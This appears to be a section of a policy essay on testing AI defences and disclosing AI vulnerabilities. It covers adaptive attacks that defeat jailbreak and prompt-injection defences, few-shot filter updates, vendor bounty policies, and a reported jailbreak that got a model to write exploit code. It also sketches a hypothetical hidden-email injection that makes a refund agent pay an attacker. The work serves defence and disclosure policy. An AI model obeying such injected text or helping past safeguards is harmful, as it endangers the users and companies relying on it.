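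Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a ready-made program not tailored to any of the defences tested, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it lowered the figure by more than 10 percent. The original figures came from specialists testing their own work. This result is close to what the testing premise predicts, though Croce and Hein had invented the program themselves.

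Other researchers soon adopted AutoAttack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, listed more than 120 defences by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known estimate, which can be lower if someone has designed a stronger attack for that model. The difference between the two figures shows how much AutoAttack is known to have missed. Researchers still use AutoAttack for image models, as in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which reports results on 1,024 images for each model tested.

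Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as the minimum that any new defence should face, and said that it was not the ultimate attack. A model that fails it has a problem, but a model could pass and still be vulnerable to a stronger attack.

### Fixed prompts for language models

Language models do not yet have a test as dependable as AutoAttack, which calculates new images for each classifier it is used on. Researchers share tests such as HarmBench for jailbreaks and AgentDojo for prompt injection in agents, but they often use them to replay a fixed list of attacks that worked on an earlier model. Those attacks are not adapted to the defence being tested, and its developers may have trained it on the same list.

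*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how misleading this can be. The group, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the attack success rates originally reported were near zero, but attacks redesigned for each defence raised the rate above 90 percent for most of them. Against one defence, which trained a model to ignore injected instructions, the rate rose from 2 percent with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96 percent with redesigned ones. Against two others, which relied on extra wording around the untrusted text, it rose from as little as 1 percent to more than 95 percent. Four separate filters placed around the model did hardly better, although one held the rate to 71 percent.

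These percentages overstate what most attackers would achieve. The researchers deliberately put no tight limit on computing power, and when testing filters, they let the attack program see how confident the filter was in each verdict, which a commercial product would normally hide. They wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, and they say the figures should not be used to rank the defences. They still think filters are worth having because filters stop unsophisticated attacks.

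Automation was less successful than it had been with images. On a selection of the tasks, the group's automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the more than 500 people who entered its online competition collectively succeeded every time. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. That now looks too strong, because AI agents have broken some real image defences unaided. But as of late 2025, a company that wanted a thorough test of a language model still had to find skilled people.

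Nasr and colleagues accept that their attack methods could be misused, but argue that withholding them would be more dangerous because companies would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. Their results support publishing methods more strongly than publishing individual prompts. An attacker can use a working prompt immediately on any product that has not blocked it. Once a vendor has blocked it, a tester can learn little from it beyond whether the block is still in place.

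### What a failed exploit proves

A company that samples its model's decisions and finds no attacks cannot rule out a small true rate, and the same goes for a tester whose exploit never works. If it fails in 100 independent trials, the highest success rate that the tester cannot rule out with 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* at which the chance of 100 failures is 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.03, or about 3 percent.

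An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts at that rate can expect about 300 successes. The tester would need about 30,000 trials in which the defence never fails to be equally confident that 10,000 attempts would produce no more than one success on average. That many trials is feasible for an automated test of a chatbot, but not for a test that requires driving a car past a sign.

Correlated trials provide less evidence than independent ones here too. If the 100 prompts are ten ideas with ten rewordings each, and the rewordings of each idea succeed or fail together, the upper limit rises to about 26 percent.

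The other problem is that the calculation covers only the attack that the tester ran, and more trials cannot fix that. The developers who reported 2 percent on AgentDojo could have estimated that figure more precisely by repeating the fixed attacks, but they needed a different attack to find the more important figure of 96 percent.

The tension between Lohn and Hoffman's two premises shows up here as well, because a brittle exploit is less dangerous but also a poorer test. Suppose that half of all models of some kind are vulnerable, and that an exploit never works on the other half. The table shows how much a tester learns when the exploit fails:

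| Share of vulnerable models on which the exploit works | Chance that the model is vulnerable after the exploit fails |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |

With the most brittle exploit, a failed attack lowers the tester's estimated probability that the model is vulnerable only from 50 percent to 47, so it is weak evidence that the model is safe. A success is conclusive in every row, so even a brittle exploit can prove that a model is vulnerable.

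Testers can partly make up for this by running many different exploits. If ten exploits each work on 10 percent of vulnerable models, independently of one another, the chance that a model is vulnerable after all ten fail drops to about 26 percent. This is why some packages combine several attacks. It is also a reason to publish a varied collection rather than one famous example, although an attacker with the same collection has ten chances instead of one.

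### Learning from a few examples

Defenders can also use an exploit to train a filter. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a developer could block a kind of jailbreak after seeing very few examples of it. They used six jailbreak strategies against three language models, each with a filter that checks incoming requests. For each strategy, they took one successful example, had another language model write up to 1,000 imitations, and trained the filter on the results and harmless requests.

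The updated filter cut the success of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6 percent on average. The researchers also tested an altered variant of each strategy that was not used in updating the filter, such as one that disguised the request with a different code. The success of these attacks fell by 93.6 percent. Of every 1,000 attempts of each kind that would have worked before, about 4 of the familiar kind and 64 of the altered kind would still get through. Much of the reduction came from the imitations. Without them, about 12 percent of attacks succeeded across both groups, compared with only about 1.3 percent with them.

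The filter refused slightly more harmless requests than before. Peng and colleagues measured this on real conversations with ChatGPT, but they caution that the filter had trained on requests from the same collection, which may have made the result look better than it should. A simpler method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, did nearly as well on familiar attacks but considerably worse on the altered ones.

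A fix like this needs updating because jailbreaks change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4 percent to 0.3 percent while it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless requests. At that rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would still block 1,000 of them.

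Much of the data came from a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them, so the defence was built partly from the public exploits it was meant to stop. The weekly retraining worked because most new jailbreaks resembled old ones. For completely new kinds of jailbreak, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that checks whether a suspicious prompt makes a model answer questions it should refuse. It raised more false alarms but caught some attacks the first missed.

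How well a filter learns depends on the attack. The filter in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) needed only two updates to reach its best performance on simple jailbreaks that follow a template. It learned more slowly on requests disguised by encoding or by translation into Zulu, and often levelled off at a lower success rate.

The most recent results come from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has updated its commercial filter since April 2026. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Software then generates about 4,000 training items, retrains the filter and checks it. The process takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's old method. In two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language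 for which the software could not write good training material.

Their figures on harmless requests are unusually informative, because they show that a filter facing an unfamiliar attack can go wrong in either direction:

| New threat | Harmful requests caught, before and after | Harmless requests blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with gambling | 43% → 99% | 18% → 1.5% |
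| Harmful requests framed as role-play | 97% → 98% | 67% → 1.7% |

The original filter caught nearly all the harmful role-play but also blocked two-thirds of the harmless role-play. Examples of the attack, paired with harmless requests in the same style, enabled the filter to distinguish the two. These rates come from test sets built around each threat, so they don't measure how often the filter blocks ordinary traffic. Sangfor employees co-wrote the paper, and the company used its own tests to decide when a threat counted as dealt with.

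Sangfor's staff collect new attacks from customers, internal exercises, research papers and security forums, which is direct evidence of a defender using published attacks. Ming and colleagues rebuilt three attacks from the research literature, kept them out of the training data and found that the updated filter handled them much better than the original. They complain that papers on new attacks rarely come with a set of test examples, and released nine sets of their own.

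None of these experiments included an attacker who studied the updated filter and redesigned the attack. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not do this, and Peng and colleagues name it as an open problem. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that such an attacker would succeed, since their redesigned attacks worked every time against one defence trained on known jailbreaks.

But the attackers added by publication mostly copy the exploit, and these filters are good at stopping copies. In the earlier invented case, publication triples the number of attackers, so defenders have to cut the success rate by two-thirds to break even. A cut of 93.6 percent would leave only about a fifth as many successes as before publication. The filter has to be in place before publication, however, and a developer can train it on an example from a private report. One working example is enough to begin.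 Publishing the example also helps organisations that run their own filters and never received the report. Peng and colleagues point out that a fast response doesn't help where a single success does serious damage.

### Vendors, deploying organisations and users

The vendor of a base model usually needs public exploit code the least, because a finder can send it the exploit privately and its staff can probably rebuild an attack from a description.

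The organisation that deploys a customised model has the strongest claim to the exploit, but what it can do with the code depends on where the model runs. If it hosts its own copy, it can use attacks that calculate from the parameters, which gives it the advantage over outsiders seen in the GCG runs. If it fine-tuned the model on a vendor's servers and never sees the parameters, it can only use code that works by sending inputs and reading outputs, and an outsider with an account on the finished product can use that code in the same way.

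End users gain the least from exploit code. A person who chats with a bank's assistant, for example, cannot retrain it or add a filter. They could run an exploit to decide how far to trust the assistant, but few would know how, and a clear statement from an independent tester would serve them better.

Open testing tools let organisations without specialists use exploits. Besides AutoAttack, they include EasyJailbreak, which packages published jailbreak strategies that need no access to a model's parameters. Peng and colleagues used it to produce the attacks in their experiment. HarmBench supplies harmful requests and a classifier that judges whether the model complied, and AgentDojo gives an agent simulated tasks with injected instructions in the material it reads. The automatic judges' verdicts need checking, because Nasr and colleagues found that attacks can fool the judge as well as the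 model. They checked all of their successful attacks by hand.

Such packages save attackers work too, as Metasploit does for ordinary software. An outsider can use a jailbreak toolkit against any public chatbot if the toolkit needs no inside access. AutoAttack is less risky because three of its four attacks require the model's parameters, which the owner has but most attackers lack.

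## Disclosure in practice: what is published, delayed or withheld

A researcher who finds a vulnerability in a commercial AI product usually has to decide whom to tell before deciding what to publish. Coordinated disclosure requires a vendor that accepts reports, but many AI vendors have no way to receive them.

### Which reports vendors accept

Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI in them. They took the companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm. For each company, they checked its website, bug bounty platforms and search engines for a way to report a vulnerability. They found none for 96 companies, or 36 percent. Another 40 percent paid for valid reports, about 16 percent accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 21 companies gave little more than a contact address.

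Only 48 companies (18 percent) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The table shows how often these policies accepted or excluded some of the main types.

| Type of report | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
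| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |

The numbers are so small that if three more companies had accepted jailbreaks, the share would have doubled to 55 percent. But the order makes sense, because vendors are most willing to accept reports of harm to themselves or their customers. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to mitigate fully. OpenAI wrote in its policy that some issues "cannot be fixed directly". A vendor can fairly decline to pay a bounty on these grounds, but they are poor reasons for not wanting to know about the problem. Google's first reason also leaves out the people whom the user might go on to harm.

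People who report AI vulnerabilities often need a working exploit before a vendor will consider the report. Eight vendors excluded AI issues without enough demonstrable impact, and five excluded issues that nobody could reproduce. Among the nine companies most welcoming to reports of AI issues, four made exceptions to their exclusions for reports that were reproducible or included a strong proof of concept. An exploit is therefore useful even if only the vendor sees it.

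A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix AI vulnerabilities. The largest group, 115 companies, had some reporting channel but did not address AI vulnerabilities. One of them, the coding-tool company Cursor, had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. Only seven companies explicitly rejected all AI reports. Piao and colleagues studied public documents rather than vendors' replies, so their figures don't show how many reports led to a fix. Vendors can be slow to acknowledge a type of attack. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor said it accepted reports of such attacks until 2023, when Google and Microsoft did.

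Only about half of the policies included disclosure guidelines, so a finder often could not tell from the policy whether or when the vendor would agree to make the details public.

### Cataloguing a flaw that nobody owns

For ordinary software, a CVE gives a flaw a common identifier and lists the affected products. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) considers what would happen if machine-learning flaws got CVEs too. Its main example is a CERT/CC note about gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. The note warns that attackers can make classifiers trained this way misclassify inputs however they like. CERT/CC gave the note its own reference number but no CVE.

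Gradient descent has no obvious vendor, because nobody owns it and no standards body maintains it. Someone who finds a vulnerability therefore has no one to agree an embargo with and no list of the products that use the method.

Deciding how many CVEs to issue is also awkward. Under the CVE rules, products that implement a method unsafely each get their own CVE if a safe implementation is possible, and share one if it isn't. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so they concluded that a single CVE would have to cover every system trained with it. An administrator would learn almost nothing from such an entry, because it would apply to nearly every neural network the organisation had.

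The severity score has a similar problem. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, and an algorithm can run in anything, including a car. Spring and colleagues arrived at the maximum score of 10.0, the same as for the React flaw, even assuming no risk to confidential information. They thought this probably reflected the unsuitability of the scale more than the danger of the flaw they were scoring.

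Security teams rely on scanners that match version numbers to CVEs, but vendors rarely reveal which algorithm or model a product uses. Spring and colleagues thought a machine-learning flaw might have a CVE without any scanner ever detecting the flaw on a working system. This supports Lohn and Hoffman's premise about testing.

Read literally, the rules seemed to entitle the gradient-descent note to a CVE, but several of the researchers and CERT/CC's analysts thought it belonged in a catalogue of general weaknesses. A trained model fits the CVE system better because it is recognisably a product, but even models have been handled inconsistently. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that ProofPudding received a CVE, while the Cylance bypass received only a note from CERT/CC.

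### Flaws beyond security

Cattell and colleagues consider the earlier question of when a model's mistake is worth reporting at all. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is nearly useless, and even thousands might call only for more training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an exploit, an easy and repeatable way past the filter, because that distinguishes a real finding from an ordinary error.

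Some serious flaws involve no attacker. Suppose a company's hiring model consistently ranks women lower than equally qualified men. Nobody has broken into anything, so the company's security team may have no reason to accept the report. Cattell and colleagues propose a separate process, coordinated flaw disclosure, for any unexpected behaviour that falls outside a model's stated intent and scope. It would add four things to the usual process:

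- Developers would write down what a model is for and what it is not for, in an extended version of the "model card" that many already publish.
- The scope could grow to include common uses that the developer had not foreseen.
- An automated system would check whether a reported flaw can be reproduced.
- An independent panel would settle disputes.

The panel matters most when only the vendor can see the full data. A vendor can dismiss a valid report of bias by claiming that the errors are within the normal range, and outsiders cannot check this. Some people also make misleading reports of bias by collecting a few embarrassing errors from a system that works well overall. Once a vendor changes a hosted model, no outsider can reproduce the original flaw.

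The process would give the adjudicators and the vendor a reproducible example without necessarily publishing it. In 2024 it was still a proposal with a pilot planned, so it was not yet known whether vendors would accept a panel's decisions.

### Researchers who publish

Spring and colleagues say academic research on attacking machine learning follows a "zero notification" norm, in which researchers publish without first notifying the people who develop or use the algorithm. They expect this norm to clash with security teams' preference for embargoes.

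Tramèr and colleagues let the inventors of the thirteen defences they broke dispute the results before submission. This differed from a usual embargo because the notice went to fellow researchers rather than to users, and nobody was waiting for a patch. This approach is reasonable for a defence that exists mainly in a research paper, but it would be less so for one that companies had already installed.

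Some researchers have released tools for attacking a whole class of commercial products. Elastic's *Why we release our security research* explains why a team at Endgame, a security company that later joined Elastic, published its work. The team wrote it a week after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Endgame had already released a "malware evasion gym", software that learns by trial and error how to alter malicious files so that machine-learning antivirus products fail to detect them. It had also released EMBER, a dataset and malware detector that other researchers could attack.

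The team argued that the gym posed little danger because its target resembled commercial products but was not a copy of one. They said that using it against a real product would take a great deal of work, and that attackers had much easier ways to break in. They also published the best defence they knew of alongside the attack. They accepted that EMBER could help an attacker, but decided that "education and transparency for researchers and defenders were ultimately paramount".

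The Cylance bypass, made public five months later, seemed to support the claim that attackers have easier methods. But if they do, defenders may gain more from blocking those methods than from testing against the gym. The team offered no evidence of how many defenders used its tools or what they learned.

The team did not favour publishing everything either. It wanted researchers to invite criticism from people with no stake in a release, and to give affected parties early notice and plenty of time. It thought some models should be kept from unskilled attackers, and suggested that outside reviewers examine dangerous ones. If the reviewers agreed that a model was dangerous, its developers would publish a report with a mitigation strategy instead of the model. The team distinguished between software and human perception because vendors can patch only software.

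### Jailbreaks and confidentiality agreements

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (August 2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who look for jailbreaks themselves, argue against both immediate publication and permanent secrecy. They say a powerful jailbreak is not safe to post openly because someone could use it to extract dangerous information before the developer has blocked it. They are especially worried about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests.

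They complain that researchers have few acceptable alternatives. OpenAI and Anthropic ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers had to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms barred researchers from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without the company's consent. OpenAI's agreement covered all prompts, findings and communications. Other large developers excluded jailbreaks from their programmes. When Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given instructions for making a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply.

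A nondisclosure agreement that ends when the vendor fixes the flaw works like an embargo. Continuing it afterwards is harder to justify. One possible reason to continue it is that attackers could adapt an old jailbreak to get past the fix, and in the filter experiments described earlier, a small share of altered attacks got through. That is a reason to withhold the exact prompt, but it does not justify forbidding the researcher from saying that the model had a weakness and how long it took to fix. The agreements can also increase the danger if they prevent a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness, and it is unclear whether they do.

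Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and could tell governments and other affected developers. Developers would also publish their criteria for judging a jailbreak's severity, since a developer that grades reports about its own model has a reason to grade them low. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, so both men would benefit from better terms for testers. Even so, they ask for far less than Lohn and Hoffman proposed.

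### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A disputed jailbreak led to the temporary withdrawal of a commercial model in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

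The US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June, while Fable 5 remained restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon had already invested $13 billion in Anthropic (Jacobs, *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*), so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

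Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration the company had seen as minor and already known, and complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. LB.ua's *Компанія Anthropic заявила що уряд США зобовязав її закрити доступ іноземцям* (2026) reported that the company also objected to a narrow potential jailbreak being grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

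In effect, Anthropic was arguing that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they wouldn't have had without it. The tests support that conclusion for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but they can't show what the same technique might have produced on harder targets. They are also Anthropic's own tests, and the company was trying to get its product back on sale. It reports that government testers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong.

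OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a claim separate from Amazon's. Soon after the launch, someone known for jailbreaking AI models publicly announced that a set of prompts had defeated the model's restrictions. Anthropic replied that the method was not a real jailbreak because it did not get past the separate classifiers that check for dangerous requests.

Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

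The company then opened a reporting programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Anyone may submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement, but Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that researchers may publish their findings once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other vendors. These terms are much closer to coordinated disclosure than those of the company's weapons programme. The two attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risks.

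### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft that Anthropic published has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and adds up scores for four things:

- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth*: how many different targets or tasks it works on.
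- *Ease of weaponisation*: how little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

A jailbreak that provides no capability gain automatically scores CJS-0. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak in that report would presumably score CJS-0.

The discoverability score depends directly on publication. A technique scores zero if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, but gets full marks once it is public. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity even though the model has not changed. This is a sensible way to measure danger to the public, but the scale does not measure what testers gain, so it can't be used to determine whether publication would be worthwhile.

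Capability gain can fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. It would have been serious if a jailbreak had made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, an exploit that is too dangerous to publish now may become safe to publish once attackers can easily achieve the same result by other means.

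### One report for several vendors

Reporting a vulnerability to one company is often not enough. Many products run on another company's model, and the finder may not know whose. A jailbreak may also work on models from several developers, who all need to hear about it at about the same time.

CERT/CC has coordinated such cases for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities into CERT/CC's existing process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it an early step towards the independent clearing house they want. The clearing house would judge reports by one standard, notify every affected developer under a limited embargo and help researchers publish afterwards.

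Using an existing centre avoids having to build a new one and persuade vendors to trust it. But FLARE-AI is at an early stage, depends on AI developers choosing to take part, and cannot make them fix anything. The problems that Spring and colleagues identified also remain, since a coordinator still has to work out which products contain a vulnerable model.

### Between secrecy and full release

A finder can publish a *description only*, covering what kind of system is vulnerable and what an attack can achieve, or *redacted examples*, which show part of the attack but leave out something important. The finder can also withhold the *code until after a fix*, give the *code to vetted testers* only, or release the *full code* immediately. Some finders may combine these options, for instance by publishing a description first and the code later.

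Three invented cases show how much depends on the vulnerability:

1. Shops customise a public image classifier to recognise goods at self-service tills. A printed pattern makes expensive goods look like cheap ones, and no retraining reliably stops it.
2. A jailbreak gets a hosted chatbot to help with a serious crime.
3. An agent reads a company's customer emails and can issue refunds. Hidden text in an email makes it send money to the attacker.

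| Release | Image classifier with no fix | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Prompt injection in an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | Testers learn to add another check, but not how exposed they are; skilled attackers get a starting point | Testers learn what kind of request to examine; attackers get a hint | Testers learn which permissions to restrict; attackers learn where to look |
| Redacted examples | Testers can recognise similar patterns; attackers get a rough design | Testers see proof that it worked; attackers may fill in the gaps | Testers may get a harmless test; attackers may be able to restore the harmful part |
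| Code after a fix | Testers may wait forever; attackers get nothing meanwhile | Testers can check the fix; attackers can try variations and other models | Testers can check their own set-up; attackers can target agents without the fix |
| Code for vetted testers | Shops in the scheme can measure their risk; attackers gain only from a leak | Other developers can check their models; attackers gain only from a leak | Companies can test before the fix; attackers gain only from a leak |
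| Full code at once | Every shop can test; attackers can make patterns using the public model | Testers and attackers can use it before the developer reacts | Testers and attackers can use it before the vendor reacts |

In the shop case, a description of the attack is enough to justify weighing the goods as well as photographing them. A shop needs the exploit code to test whether its own customised classifier is vulnerable and whether scales are worth buying. Waiting for a fix would mean keeping the code secret permanently, so the finder needs to set a publication date or decide that a mitigation, such as the scales, counts as a fix.

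Sharing the code with vetted shops looks attractive, but the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for *n* recipients:

- 10 recipients: about 10 percent
- 50 recipients: about 39 percent
- 200 recipients: about 87 percent

A small scheme for sharing the code leaves out most shops, and a large one will probably leak. When there is no fix, a leak does nearly as much damage in the second year as in the first. The scheme still gives its members time to install scales before shoplifters get the code. Nasr and colleagues had an easier decision with their Gmail attack. They offered it to universities after Google had installed a mitigation, so a leak would have done less harm to Gmail's users.

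The reason to wait is strongest in the chatbot case, because the developer can act on a private report and the people at risk can do nothing with the code. But "after a fix" is ambiguous if the jailbreak works on four developers' models, and three block it within a week while the fourth never replies. Publishing immediately puts the fourth model's potential victims at risk, but waiting for its developer may delay publication forever. A fixed deadline, as in ordinary disclosure, would put pressure on that developer. Once the deadline passes, the finder can name the model and describe the weakness without publishing the prompt.

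Redaction is less useful for chatbot exploits than it sounds, because an attacker who has the prompt has the whole exploit, even if the finder removes the chatbot's dangerous answer. If the finder removes the prompt instead, the public still sees evidence that the safeguards failed. That may be enough for a regulator, but no one can use it to test another model.

In the refund case, the vendor may be able to fix the agent centrally, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, but each company decides what its own agent is allowed to do. A company can require a person to approve refunds as soon as it reads a description of the attack, but it needs an example to test whether its agent obeys hidden text. The finder can make a safe example by replacing the instruction to send money with one to add a certain word to the reply.

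That change makes the test harmless to run, but an attacker can easily put the original instruction back. If the hard part was finding a way to get the hidden text past the vendor's filters, the finder could leave that method out instead. Attackers would then have to work it out themselves, but the published example would fail against every agent with those filters, including vulnerable ones. A company that ran it might wrongly conclude that its agent was safe, as Davidson feared would happen with the React exploits that didn't work.
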